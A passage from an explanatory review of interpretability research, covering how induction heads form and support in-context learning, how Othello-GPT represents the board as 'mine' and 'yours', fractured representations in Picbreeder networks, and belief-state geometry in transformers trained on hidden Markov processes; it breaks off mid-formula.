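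The match between query and key uses only the mark, and the value and output matrices then move only the token "D". Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition, because the earlier head's output enters the later head through its key. An earlier head can also feed a later head's query (Q-composition) or value (V-composition). There is evidence that GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, has a second kind of induction circuit that uses the query. In this circuit, an early head attends to the previous copy of the current token and fetches its position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one.

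Elhage and colleagues tested whether these heads follow a rule or just reflect common word pairs by giving the model a string of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to an earlier copy of the token that would come next. The weights also suggested that the heads follow a rule. A matrix that maps tokens to themselves tends to have positive eigenvalues, and every induction head had strongly positive eigenvalues in both the matrix that matches tokens and the one that copies them.

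### The bump in the loss curve

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use what is in its prompt without any change to its weights. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Across 34 transformers, they identified induction heads purely by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. To qualify, a head had to attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's logit.

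In models with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared suddenly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Before this window, the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats below the loss at the 50th. Afterwards the gap was about 0.4 nats, which corresponds to a probability for the right token about one and a half times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a bump where it fell more steeply than before or after. One-layer models had no bump and no induction heads.

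Changes in individual predictions also fit the idea that models learn to copy earlier patterns. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models became much better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs". A general improvement in language ability wouldn't explain why that prediction got worse.

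Two interventions went beyond correlation. In one, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key of the current token with that of the token before:

k′ⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports two interventions. The first changed the architecture so that each attention head mixes a token's key with the previous token's key, using a learned weight between 0 and 1. An induction head then no longer needs a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier in training. The second intervention removed heads from trained models. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

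Olsson and colleagues stressed that the evidence was weaker for large models. They had no ablations of their full-scale models and only about 15 snapshots of training for each, so two changes could easily seem to coincide. The changes could also have a common cause. If the bump marks the point at which a model learns to combine layers in general, many other circuits might form at the same time as induction heads. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found heads that copied random tokens and also did something more abstract. One attended to the corresponding word when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier examples of the right category in an invented classification task. These examples made it plausible that one mechanism covers both exact and approximate matching, but they didn't show how much of the in-context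 learning in large models depends on it.

### Why the circuit forms suddenly

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied how the induction circuit forms in two-layer transformers without MLPs. Each training example showed two labelled images and then repeated one of them, and the network had to give its label. The labels changed at random from one example to the next, so the network could only get the answer from the context. It soon learned to pick one of the two labels present, which gave 50 per cent accuracy. Accuracy stayed at that level for a long time and then rose abruptly to 99.99 per cent.

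To find the cause, Singh and colleagues trained a network with a single induction head. From the start of training, they fixed parts of the circuit at the values a finished circuit would produce and let the network learn the rest, a method they call clamping.

| Part supplied from the start | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
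| Everything the previous-token head does | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying of the label | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| The previous-token head and copying | Almost smoothly |
| The whole of matching, including the previous-token head | Smoothly |

One study concluded that three subcircuits interact in an induction head: the previous-token head, the match between query and key, and the copying of the label to the output. Earlier accounts had mostly taken copying for granted. The experiment does not show that the three must form in a fixed order. When the network has to learn only one of them, it learns quickly and without a plateau. The plateau in ordinary training comes from having to learn all three at once, because none of them reduces the loss much until the other two work.

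A toy model makes this clearer. Let the strengths of the three subcircuits be a, b and c, let the output be their product, and let the target be 1. With a loss of ½(1 − abc)², gradient descent changes a at the rate

da/dt = bc(1 − abc)

If all three start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If b and c are already 1, it is 0.9, or ninety times as fast. In the first case, all three numbers grow slowly until they are large enough to speed up each other's growth. From outside, this looks like a sudden change, much as grokking does.

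The finished networks had more induction heads than they needed. One head on its own reached 98 per cent accuracy, but removing it lowered the network's accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the other heads together could do the same job. Networks with one available head in the second layer also solved the task, though they took longer.

### What the training data change

The training data influence when the circuit appears. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of different images, the network took longer to learn to match but not to copy. Increasing the number of labels delayed only copying. They suggest that a larger vocabulary might also delay induction heads in language models, though they didn't test this.

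Longer contexts should delay the circuit too. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time before an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length roughly quadruples that time. They derived this for a simplified transformer and a minimal task, and it may not carry over directly to ordinary text.

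*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces a head back to the training examples that helped it form. For induction heads, the method was better at finding these examples when it used both where the head attends and what it copies than when it used only where the head attends. This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that copying is a separate thing to learn.

Researchers can also transplant the circuit. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) studied language models with 127 million parameters that had been trained on natural language before their main training. After 10 million words of the main training, their perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 45 per cent lower than that of models started from random weights. Most of this advantage came from one induction circuit, which gave about 80 per cent of the benefit at 30 million words when grafted into an otherwise random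 model. The circuit had the wiring Elhage and colleagues described, since removing two previous-token heads reduced one induction head's score from 0.70 to 0.01. By 300 million words the advantage in perplexity was only 1 per cent, presumably because the other models had learned to do the same from the data.

### Copying a pattern and recognising a task

People often use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, rather than a loss that falls over the length of a text. For example, given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a good model answers "late". Literal copying can't produce this answer because "late" isn't in the prompt. The model needs some representation of the task, which is to give the opposite.

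Certain attention heads carry a representation of the task, known as a function vector. Researchers find these heads by patching, in which they average a head's output over many intact prompts for a task, then substitute that average for the head's output on a prompt whose example answers they have shuffled. If the right answer becomes more likely, the head carries information about the task.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, taking the top 2 per cent of heads by each measure. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the others. Function vector heads still typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Removing the strongest induction heads will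 therefore also damage some function vector heads, which could explain why earlier ablations seemed to show that few-shot learning depends on induction.

When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top function vector heads, few-shot accuracy in models with over a billion parameters fell no more than when they removed random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads lowered accuracy much more, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

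The measure used by Olsson and colleagues gave the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the improvement between the 50th and 500th tokens more than removing function vector heads did, although this gap shrank as models got larger. So the 2022 paper was probably right that induction heads help models use long contexts, but its measure was a poor proxy for few-shot learning.

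Larger models still rely on induction heads when a task depends on repetition. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on synthetic token sequences. Without induction heads, the accuracy of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance, so it must have had another way of predicting the sequences. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

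### Copying tokens and copying meanings

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguished heads that copy the next token from heads that copy a whole word or name. For example, one tokenizer splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". A token induction head at "w" attends to the earlier "ax" and copies it. A concept induction head attends to the end of the next word, where models tend to store its meaning. To find concept induction heads, Feucht and colleagues patched each head's output at the position just before a word and measured whether the word's second token became more likely. A head that raises the probability of "ax" before the model has reached "w" is probably carrying information about the whole word.

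In Llama-2-7B, removing token induction heads ruined the model's copying of random tokens but left translation intact. Removing concept induction heads damaged its ability to translate and to produce synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy random tokens. The model could copy lists of English words after either removal, since either type of head was enough for that task. Results were similar for two other models, but the effects of removing token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

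Without 32 of its token induction heads, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat. It dropped the phrase "not without pleasure" and changed "in many cases" to "many times". When copying a Python loop, Llama-3-8B produced an equivalent one-line list comprehension instead. In both cases, the model kept the meaning but not the exact wording.

Feucht and colleagues then moved the outputs of concept heads from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish into Italian to a prompt translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. Llama-2-7B answered with the Chinese word for "child". Moving the outputs of function vector heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one made the model answer in English without changing the answer's meaning. The concept heads carried the word to translate, and the function vector heads carried the target language. The separation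 isn't complete, since the strongest concept head in each of the two Llama models was also its strongest function vector head.

### The order in which features and circuits appear

Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of how networks learn is taking shape, but the theory they describe deals mainly with coarse statistics of training and leaves individual mechanisms to interpretability. Researchers infer the order of events in the training of full-scale language models by comparing saved snapshots. Much of the evidence comes from Pythia, a family of open models with 154 published snapshots each.

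At first, a model learns little except how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) found that early in Pythia's training the loss came close to the lowest value these statistics alone allow. Most features began to form only around step 1,000 of 143,000. To track features, they trained a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for 32 training snapshots but gives each feature a separate direction in every snapshot. If a feature's vector is close to zero in a snapshot, the model doesn't yet have the feature or has lost it. Around step 1,000, most features turned until they were nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions. After that they rotated slowly, and most persisted for over 60 per cent of the snapshots.

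In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between training steps 1,000 and 5,000. Those that respond to repeated patterns or the wider context appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits the induction circuit, which needs information about previous tokens. More complex features also tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

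Yin and Steinhardt found earlier dates when they looked at attention heads. Across the Pythia models, induction heads emerged at around step 1,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. The two studies measured different things, though. Yin and Steinhardt counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the right place in repeated random tokens, whereas Ge and colleagues looked for directions in one middle layer that respond to repetition in ordinary text. The attention pattern may emerge first and the features that build on it later, but neither study tested this directly.

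Many function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function vector head into an induction head. They suspect that learning induction helps the model develop the more complex function vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may perform several functions at once, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied. The first explanation doesn't account for function vector heads that never had high induction scores. Suppressing induction heads throughout training would be a better test than observing them.

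*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) studied models that gain layers during training. Each early addition of layers briefly disrupted induction, but it soon recovered. Most of the strongest induction heads in the final model were copies of early induction heads that had been trained further. Function vector heads again emerged later.

In ordinary training, the induction circuit appears early, but its membership later changes. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined three models with about a billion active parameters at ten snapshots each. Within the first 0.3 to 2 per cent of training, two-thirds of the heads in the final circuit already qualified as induction heads. Many other heads also qualified then but later dropped out, so the early and final circuits shared only about a third of their combined members. For example, if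 the early circuit has ten heads and the final one has six, with four in both, the early circuit contains two-thirds of the final one, but the shared heads are only a third of the twelve in total.

Some heads that stopped scoring as induction heads became attention sinks, which attend to the first token regardless of the text, and removing these no longer affected induction. Others came to attend to earlier copies of the current token. These no longer met the definition of an induction head, but removing them still harmed induction, so the usual score does not identify the whole circuit. In two of the models, attention sinks took 10 to 20 times as many training tokens to become common as induction heads did. One of these models already had induction heads in its earliest published snapshot, at 20 billion tokens, so its true gap may be larger.

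Features also keep changing during training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found that detectors for single tokens in Pythia gave way to detectors for whole grammatical classes, such as nouns derived from verbs, and that this shift continued after the model's accuracy had stopped improving.

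## The board state inside a network trained on Othello moves

An induction head can only copy what is already in the text, but the right continuation often depends on a situation that the text implies without fully describing. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested whether a transformer can keep track of such a situation. They trained one on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the board, and then looked for a representation of the board state in its activations.

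In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The list of moves determines the board, but because a disc can change colour many times, working out who holds a given square can mean following the game from the beginning.

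### Training on moves alone

Li and colleagues' network, Othello-GPT, had eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The embeddings started random, so nothing in the input indicated that B4 is next to C4. One version was trained on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, and another on about 110,000 championship games. Both were trained only to predict the next move.

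On games it had not seen, the version trained on synthetic games gave an illegal move as its top prediction 0.01 per cent of the time. The version trained on championship games did so 5.17 per cent of the time, and an untrained network 93.29 per cent. To check whether the network had just memorised sequences, Li and colleagues trained another without games that opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

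### Reading the board and changing it

For each square, Li and colleagues trained a probe to classify it as black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47 per cent of the time. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong in every layer, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7 per cent wrong after the network's seventh layer. On the untrained network, the same kind of probe never got below 25 per cent, so the probe probably wasn't computing the board on its own from traces of the moves.

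The opening offers a way to test whether the network uses this board. In Li and colleagues' notation, letters stand for rows and numbers for columns. After Black plays C5, Black holds C5, D4, D5 and E5, White holds E4, and White's legal replies are C4, C6 and E6. If D5 were white, a move at C6 would no longer trap any black discs, and the legal replies would be B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. So if the network's predictions depend on the represented board, changing D5 to white in the representation should make C6 unlikely and B5, D3 and F5 likely.

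Li and colleagues made such changes by gradient descent on the activation x, with the probe's weights fixed:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board, and α is the step size. The researchers repeated the edit in every layer from a middle one onwards, because later layers also draw on activations that the edit hasn't changed. In one example, the square went back to its original colour in the layer after the first edit, and the change lasted only after further edits.

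They did this for 1,000 positions that can occur in a legal game and 1,000 that cannot. For an edited board with N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal ones it missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors on the possible positions and 0.06 on the impossible ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 without the edit. The impossible positions are the harder test because the network can't have learned what to play in them from its training games.

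Li and colleagues also changed one square at a time to map which squares mattered to a prediction. In the network trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered in the network trained on championship games, which makes sense because experts choose moves for strategic reasons.

### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes work almost perfectly on the same network if they classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". "Mine" means that the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, so Black's discs are "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next.

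| What the probe had to predict | Type of probe | Accuracy in its best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white or empty | Nonlinear | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours or empty | Linear | 99.6% |

The choice of labels matters because a linear probe can fail to recover a disc's colour even when the activation contains enough information to determine it. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. The disc is black when m × t = 1. Suppose the activation contains m and t along separate directions, and a linear probe computes am + bt + c, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. For black discs, m and t are both 1 or both −1, and the probe's outputs in these two cases add up to 2c. For white discs, m and t have opposite signs, and the two outputs also add up to 2c. No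 choice of a, b and c works, because 2c would have to be both positive and negative. A probe with a hidden layer can combine m and t to recover the colour.

Linear probes reached 75 per cent accuracy for black and white, but this result provides little information about the network. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared probes on the activations with a much simpler record of which player placed a disc on each square, ignoring all later changes of colour. Adding the activations to this record did not improve a linear prediction of black and white. For "mine" and "yours", it raised accuracy by 18 percentage points, so those probes must recover something about which discs have changed colour.

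The new probes also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for a square to the residual stream to turn the opponent's disc there into the player's own. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method and 2.72 with no edit. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left an average of 0.02 errors.

A probe therefore tests a hypothesis about the form of a representation as well as its content, and a low score may only mean that the researcher guessed the form wrongly. Nanda and colleagues call this danger "projecting our preconceptions". A network that labels pieces "mine" and "yours", rather than black and white as a spectator naturally would, needs to learn the rule for a legal move only once, because the rule is the same for both players. Researchers found the right form here by trying it, whereas for some simpler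 processes theory predicts the geometry of a network's representations in advance.

Other networks have given similar results. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that linear probes on chess-playing language models also succeed when they label pieces "mine" or "yours" and fail when they label them white or black. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

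### What carries over to a new task

A network can predict legal moves without representing the complete board, because two different boards often allow exactly the same moves and the network doesn't need to distinguish them to predict the next move. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that a network with a real model of the board should rely on it when learning something new.

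They trained their own networks on Othello, including a 12-layer transformer whose top prediction was legal 99.9 per cent of the time. They then created 100 small tasks. Each task gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, so two lists of moves that led to the same board always had the same label. For each task, they trained a copy of the network further on 100 examples and recorded its answers to other lists of moves. A network that learns in terms of boards should give matching answers for lists that lead to the same board and unrelated answers for lists that lead to different boards.

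On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict Othello moves had not improved either score. The trained transformer was worse at telling boards apart when they had the same legal moves, scoring 0.46, compared with 0.63 when the legal moves differed. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output the whole board, the networks often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves.

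A similar gap appeared in physics. A transformer predicted the orbits of planets almost perfectly, but after further training to predict the force of gravity, its answers implied a different, nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems.

These results are good evidence that the networks don't treat the board as the natural unit when they generalise from a few examples, but weaker evidence about whether they represent the board at all. Earlier training on Othello moves raised the transformer's accuracy from 75 to 96 per cent when judging which colour had more discs, and it helped with two other questions about the board. The random-label test was also quite narrow, since its inputs were 210 orderings of the same ten opening moves. A network's activations also contain information other than the board, such as the order of the moves, and a network learning a new task from only 100 examples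 may use that instead. Othello-GPT could therefore use its representation of the board to predict moves, as the interventions indicate, and still fail this test.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) also distinguishes having an accurate map from using it well. It found a highly accurate internal map of the streets in a transformer trained on random walks through Manhattan, and used interventions to establish that the network navigated with this map. It still concludes that neither good predictions nor an accurate representation is enough to determine how a network models its world.

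### Two networks that draw the same skull

Networks that give the same output for every input can still work very differently inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, showed this with a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. Each image came from a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. There was no target image. Visitors picked the images they liked out of 15, and the site mutated and combined the networks behind them, sometimes adding neurons.

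Kumar and colleagues converted the network that draws the skull into an ordinary layered network that performs exactly the same computation. They then trained the same architecture from random weights, using gradient descent, to reproduce the skull. The two networks produce pictures that look the same. Each network's only input is a position in the picture, so a neuron's responses at every position can be plotted as another picture. These plots show how each network builds up the skull.

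In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and stayed, and different neurons corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's internal patterns were irregular and showed no symmetry until the output. Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight changed how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture. Networks that produced images of a butterfly and an apple gave similar results.

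Kumar and colleagues describe the trained network as a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because it handles one idea, such as the shape shared by both sides of the face, in several unconnected places, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. They hypothesise that training a network towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, and that these limit how well it can generalise, create and learn. They suspect the order of learning matters. Among the skull's ancestors on Picbreeder, symmetry appeared long before anything resembling a face, so every later image could build on it.

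Kumar and colleagues also plotted combinations of neurons and changed weights in random directions, in case the trained network was just as orderly but stored its features along directions that don't line up with single neurons. Again, only the evolved skull varied in meaningful ways.

The experiment is also limited to three images, and gradient descent trained each network on the whole picture, which left no unseen data to test whether a tidier network would do better. The evidence about large language models is indirect. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 could do both, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this might reflect either a more unified method or just better coverage. They also don't claim that gradient descent always causes fracture. It produced regular waves in modular addition, and evolution towards a fixed target image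 has also produced bloated networks.

Later work suggests that the outcome depends on details of the network and its training. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) got partly symmetric features from gradient descent by keeping the sparse wiring of an evolved network. They also got them from a dense network by repeatedly removing neurons that closely resembled others in their layer and retraining, which in one case reduced 5,477 weights to 343. Three standard ways of removing the same number of weights didn't produce these features. The best depth differed from image to image.

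Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the loss instead. They trained a second network to compress the first one's activations, and penalised the first network when its activations were hard to compress. The butterfly network's features became visibly more regular. A transformer learning division mod 97 grokked in about a twelfth of the steps it needed with weight decay alone. The transformer result is the best evidence so far that regular representations help a network learn, although division mod 97 itself has a very regular solution.

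*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human visitors with vision-language models. The resulting skull network was less fractured than one trained by gradient descent, but it had no neat controls for features like the eyes or mouth. An open-ended search without people may therefore give only some of the benefit.

### How Othello-GPT works out the board

Kumar and colleagues count Othello-GPT as another case of fracture. They cite evidence that it works out the board state using many local rules, much as language models seem to use many heuristics for arithmetic. When a player has just moved at A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one such rule assigns B4, C4 and D4 to that player. This is often right, but the rule doesn't check the colours of the discs. If B4 already belonged to the player, the move traps nothing along that line, and C4 may still belong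 to the opponent. Other rules then have to correct the mistake. The evidence does not rule out a more compact algorithm operating alongside these rules.

Nanda and colleagues also found that attention heads in the first layer pass on information about which squares have been played. Immediately after this step, a linear probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 per cent accuracy. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits a board divided into "mine" and "yours". They also found a direction for each square that marks whether the latest move flipped its disc. Subtracting this direction makes the network predict moves as if the disc had not been flipped, with an average of 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 without the subtraction.

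A person would update the board one move at a time. Othello-GPT can't do this for a whole game, because it would need up to 60 steps in sequence and has only eight layers. It must use a shortcut, so finding local rules in it counts less against it than it might seem. Still, a shortcut could in principle apply one general rule to all squares and directions, whereas the rule for A4 applies to only one place on the board.

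The network may not always need its internal representation of the board to predict legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct legal moves from an earlier layer than the one where they could read the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. By then most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler method might be enough. Editing the board representation late in the game still changed the predictions, reducing the average number of errors, measured against the legal moves on the edited board, from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for predicting moves, or that it makes a rough prediction early and refines it using the board.

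The network seems to have only one linear copy of the board, at least after the layer that *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) examined. Probes there were 99.4 per cent accurate, but once the directions they used were removed, newly trained probes did no better than chance. This doesn't rule out a nonlinear copy. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) also points out that separate probes for each square ignore the fact that squares and colours are distinct concepts, so they can't establish whether the network has a common way of combining the two.

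There is strong evidence that Othello-GPT represents a board and uses it, because researchers can read nearly every square and can change the predicted moves by editing one, even on boards that no legal game could produce. How the network computes that board is much less clear. Researchers have identified some of the heads, directions and rules involved, but they can't yet write down a procedure that accounts for every square, whereas they can write one for the answers in modular addition. It is also uncertain whether longer training would merge the local rules into more general ones.

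## Belief states in networks trained on hidden Markov processes

The moves of an Othello game determine the board exactly. Most sequences give less information about the state that produced them, so a good predictor has to assign probabilities to several possible states. For sequences from a hidden Markov process, researchers can calculate the correct probabilities at every step, and so predict what a network should represent before they look inside it.

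A hidden Markov process is always in one of a set of hidden states. At each step it emits a symbol and may move to another state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees only the symbols. A belief state is the list of probabilities that an ideal observer who knows the rules of the process would assign to the hidden states after seeing the symbols so far.

### Updating a belief

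Suppose a process has two states and emits A or B. State 1 emits A with probability 0.8 and state 2 with probability 0.2. Each state persists to the next step with probability 0.9. An observer starts with the belief (0.5, 0.5) and sees an A.

1. The observer multiplies each probability by the chance that the state emits A, which gives (0.4, 0.1). Dividing by the total, 0.5, gives (0.8, 0.2).
2. The state may then change. The probability of state 1 becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the new belief is (0.74, 0.26).

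A second A would raise the probability of state 1 to 0.835, while a B would lower it to 0.433. For any hidden Markov process, the update is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

where η is the belief, written as a row of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table for the symbol x. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j.

A belief about three hidden states consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probabilities. Observing a symbol moves every point, typically squeezing the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy inside itself. Three possible symbols make three copies, the next symbol puts three smaller copies inside each of those, and so on. The set of reachable beliefs can be a fractal, a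 shape with similar detail at every scale. A simpler process, which repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit, also has three hidden states, but an observer who starts with no information can reach only seven beliefs.

### A fractal in the residual stream

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such a fractal in a transformer. They trained it only to predict the next symbol in sequences from Mess3, a hidden Markov process with three states and three symbols. Each state persists with probability 0.9 and has its own most likely symbol, which appears 85 per cent of the time. The transformer had four layers with one attention head each, and a residual stream of 64 numbers.

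Shai and colleagues ran the trained network on every possible input up to its limit of ten symbols and calculated the exact belief state for each. They then used linear regression to map the final residual stream to the three probabilities in each belief state. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of 0.0004, or a typical error of roughly 0.02 in a probability.

A regression with 64 input variables might produce a convincing shape by accident, so they ran several controls. When they fitted the map on 20 per cent of the network's inputs and tested it on the other 80 per cent, the fractal still appeared. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. The shape also emerged gradually during training, and the regression's error fell as the network's predictions improved.

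### Why the next symbol is not enough

Two beliefs can give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different ones for the symbol after that. This happens in the process that repeats 0, 1 and a random binary digit. After seeing "01", an observer who started with no information knows that the random digit comes next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely, and that a 0 must follow it. After "10", the next digit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is a 1 with probability 0.75. A predictor that kept only the next-digit probabilities would lose this difference and predict the digit after next less accurately.

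This argument holds strictly for a recurrent network, which carries forward only its internal state. A transformer can look back at earlier symbols and start its computation again at each position, and Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers is much less obvious. They also cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that predicts perfectly without representing beliefs linearly. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether training leads to belief states.

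To test it, Shai and colleagues used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many with identical next-symbol probabilities. No single layer, including the final one, represented these beliefs well, but all the layers together did. Distances between the beliefs recovered from the network matched the true distances closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and matched the distances between next-symbol probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31). Combining the layers gives the regression several times as many inputs, so this evidence is a little weaker than the result for Mess3.

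Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026), in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, avoided that problem by mixing two versions of Mess3 that used the same three symbols. Each sequence came from only one version. An ideal observer has to infer both which version is active and that version's current state, so the beliefs vary in five dimensions, while the next-symbol probabilities vary in only two. A linear map from a single layer recovered the full beliefs on new sequences with an R² of about 0.985, compared with 0.45 for an untrained network.

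Ordinary training text also comes from a mixture of sources. Simplex (2025), the research organisation behind much of this work, suggests that induction heads are one way to identify the source from context. In its experiments, recurrent networks, which have no attention heads, showed similar sudden drops in loss, so induction heads may be one case of something more general.

### Reading the triangle and moving it

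A good fit doesn't always show that a network learned anything. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on processes with four hidden states and recovered the beliefs with an R² of up to 0.925. The same method worked about as well on an untrained transformer, and as well or better on a record of the last four symbols. States in these processes persist less than in Mess3, so recent symbols probably contain most of what an observer needs to infer the hidden state. The large gap between trained and untrained networks in Ray and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of learning.

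Shai and colleagues didn't test whether their network uses the plane in which they found the fractal. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this on the same network in *Pretty Linear Liars*. When they moved activations within the plane found by ordinary regression to mimic a change in belief, the network's predictions hardly changed.

The problem lies in how regression assigns weights. Along each principal component of the activations (a direction of variation uncorrelated with the others), the weight is

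w = covariance with the belief / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples. Ordinary regression sets λ to zero, so a direction that hardly varies gets an enormous weight if it has even a slight correlation with the belief. In this network, a single direction that varied by about a billionth of a unit held over 90 per cent of the squared weight. Testing on new inputs didn't expose the problem, because the correlation was there too.

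Ridge regression uses a positive λ, which limits these weights. Emneby and colleagues chose the λ that made interventions work best. Moving activations in the resulting plane changed the predictions mostly as the theory requires, with about a hundredth of the error that interventions in the ordinary plane produced. But the fractal in this plane was visibly distorted, and the squared error of the recovered beliefs was about 40 times as large. The network seems to use something close to a belief state, but much of the fine detail in the sharpest picture comes from directions that don't affect its output.

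### Parallel attention and step-by-step updates

The update rule calculates each belief from the previous one. Attention can't work step by step like this within a layer, because a head handles all positions at once and adds up contributions from earlier positions. In the first layer, each contribution can depend on the symbol at its own position but not on the symbols around it.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out the best approximation under this restriction. It starts with the probabilities before any symbols, π, and adds a separate correction for each one:

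belief ≈ π + Σₛ [P(current state | symbol at position s) − π]

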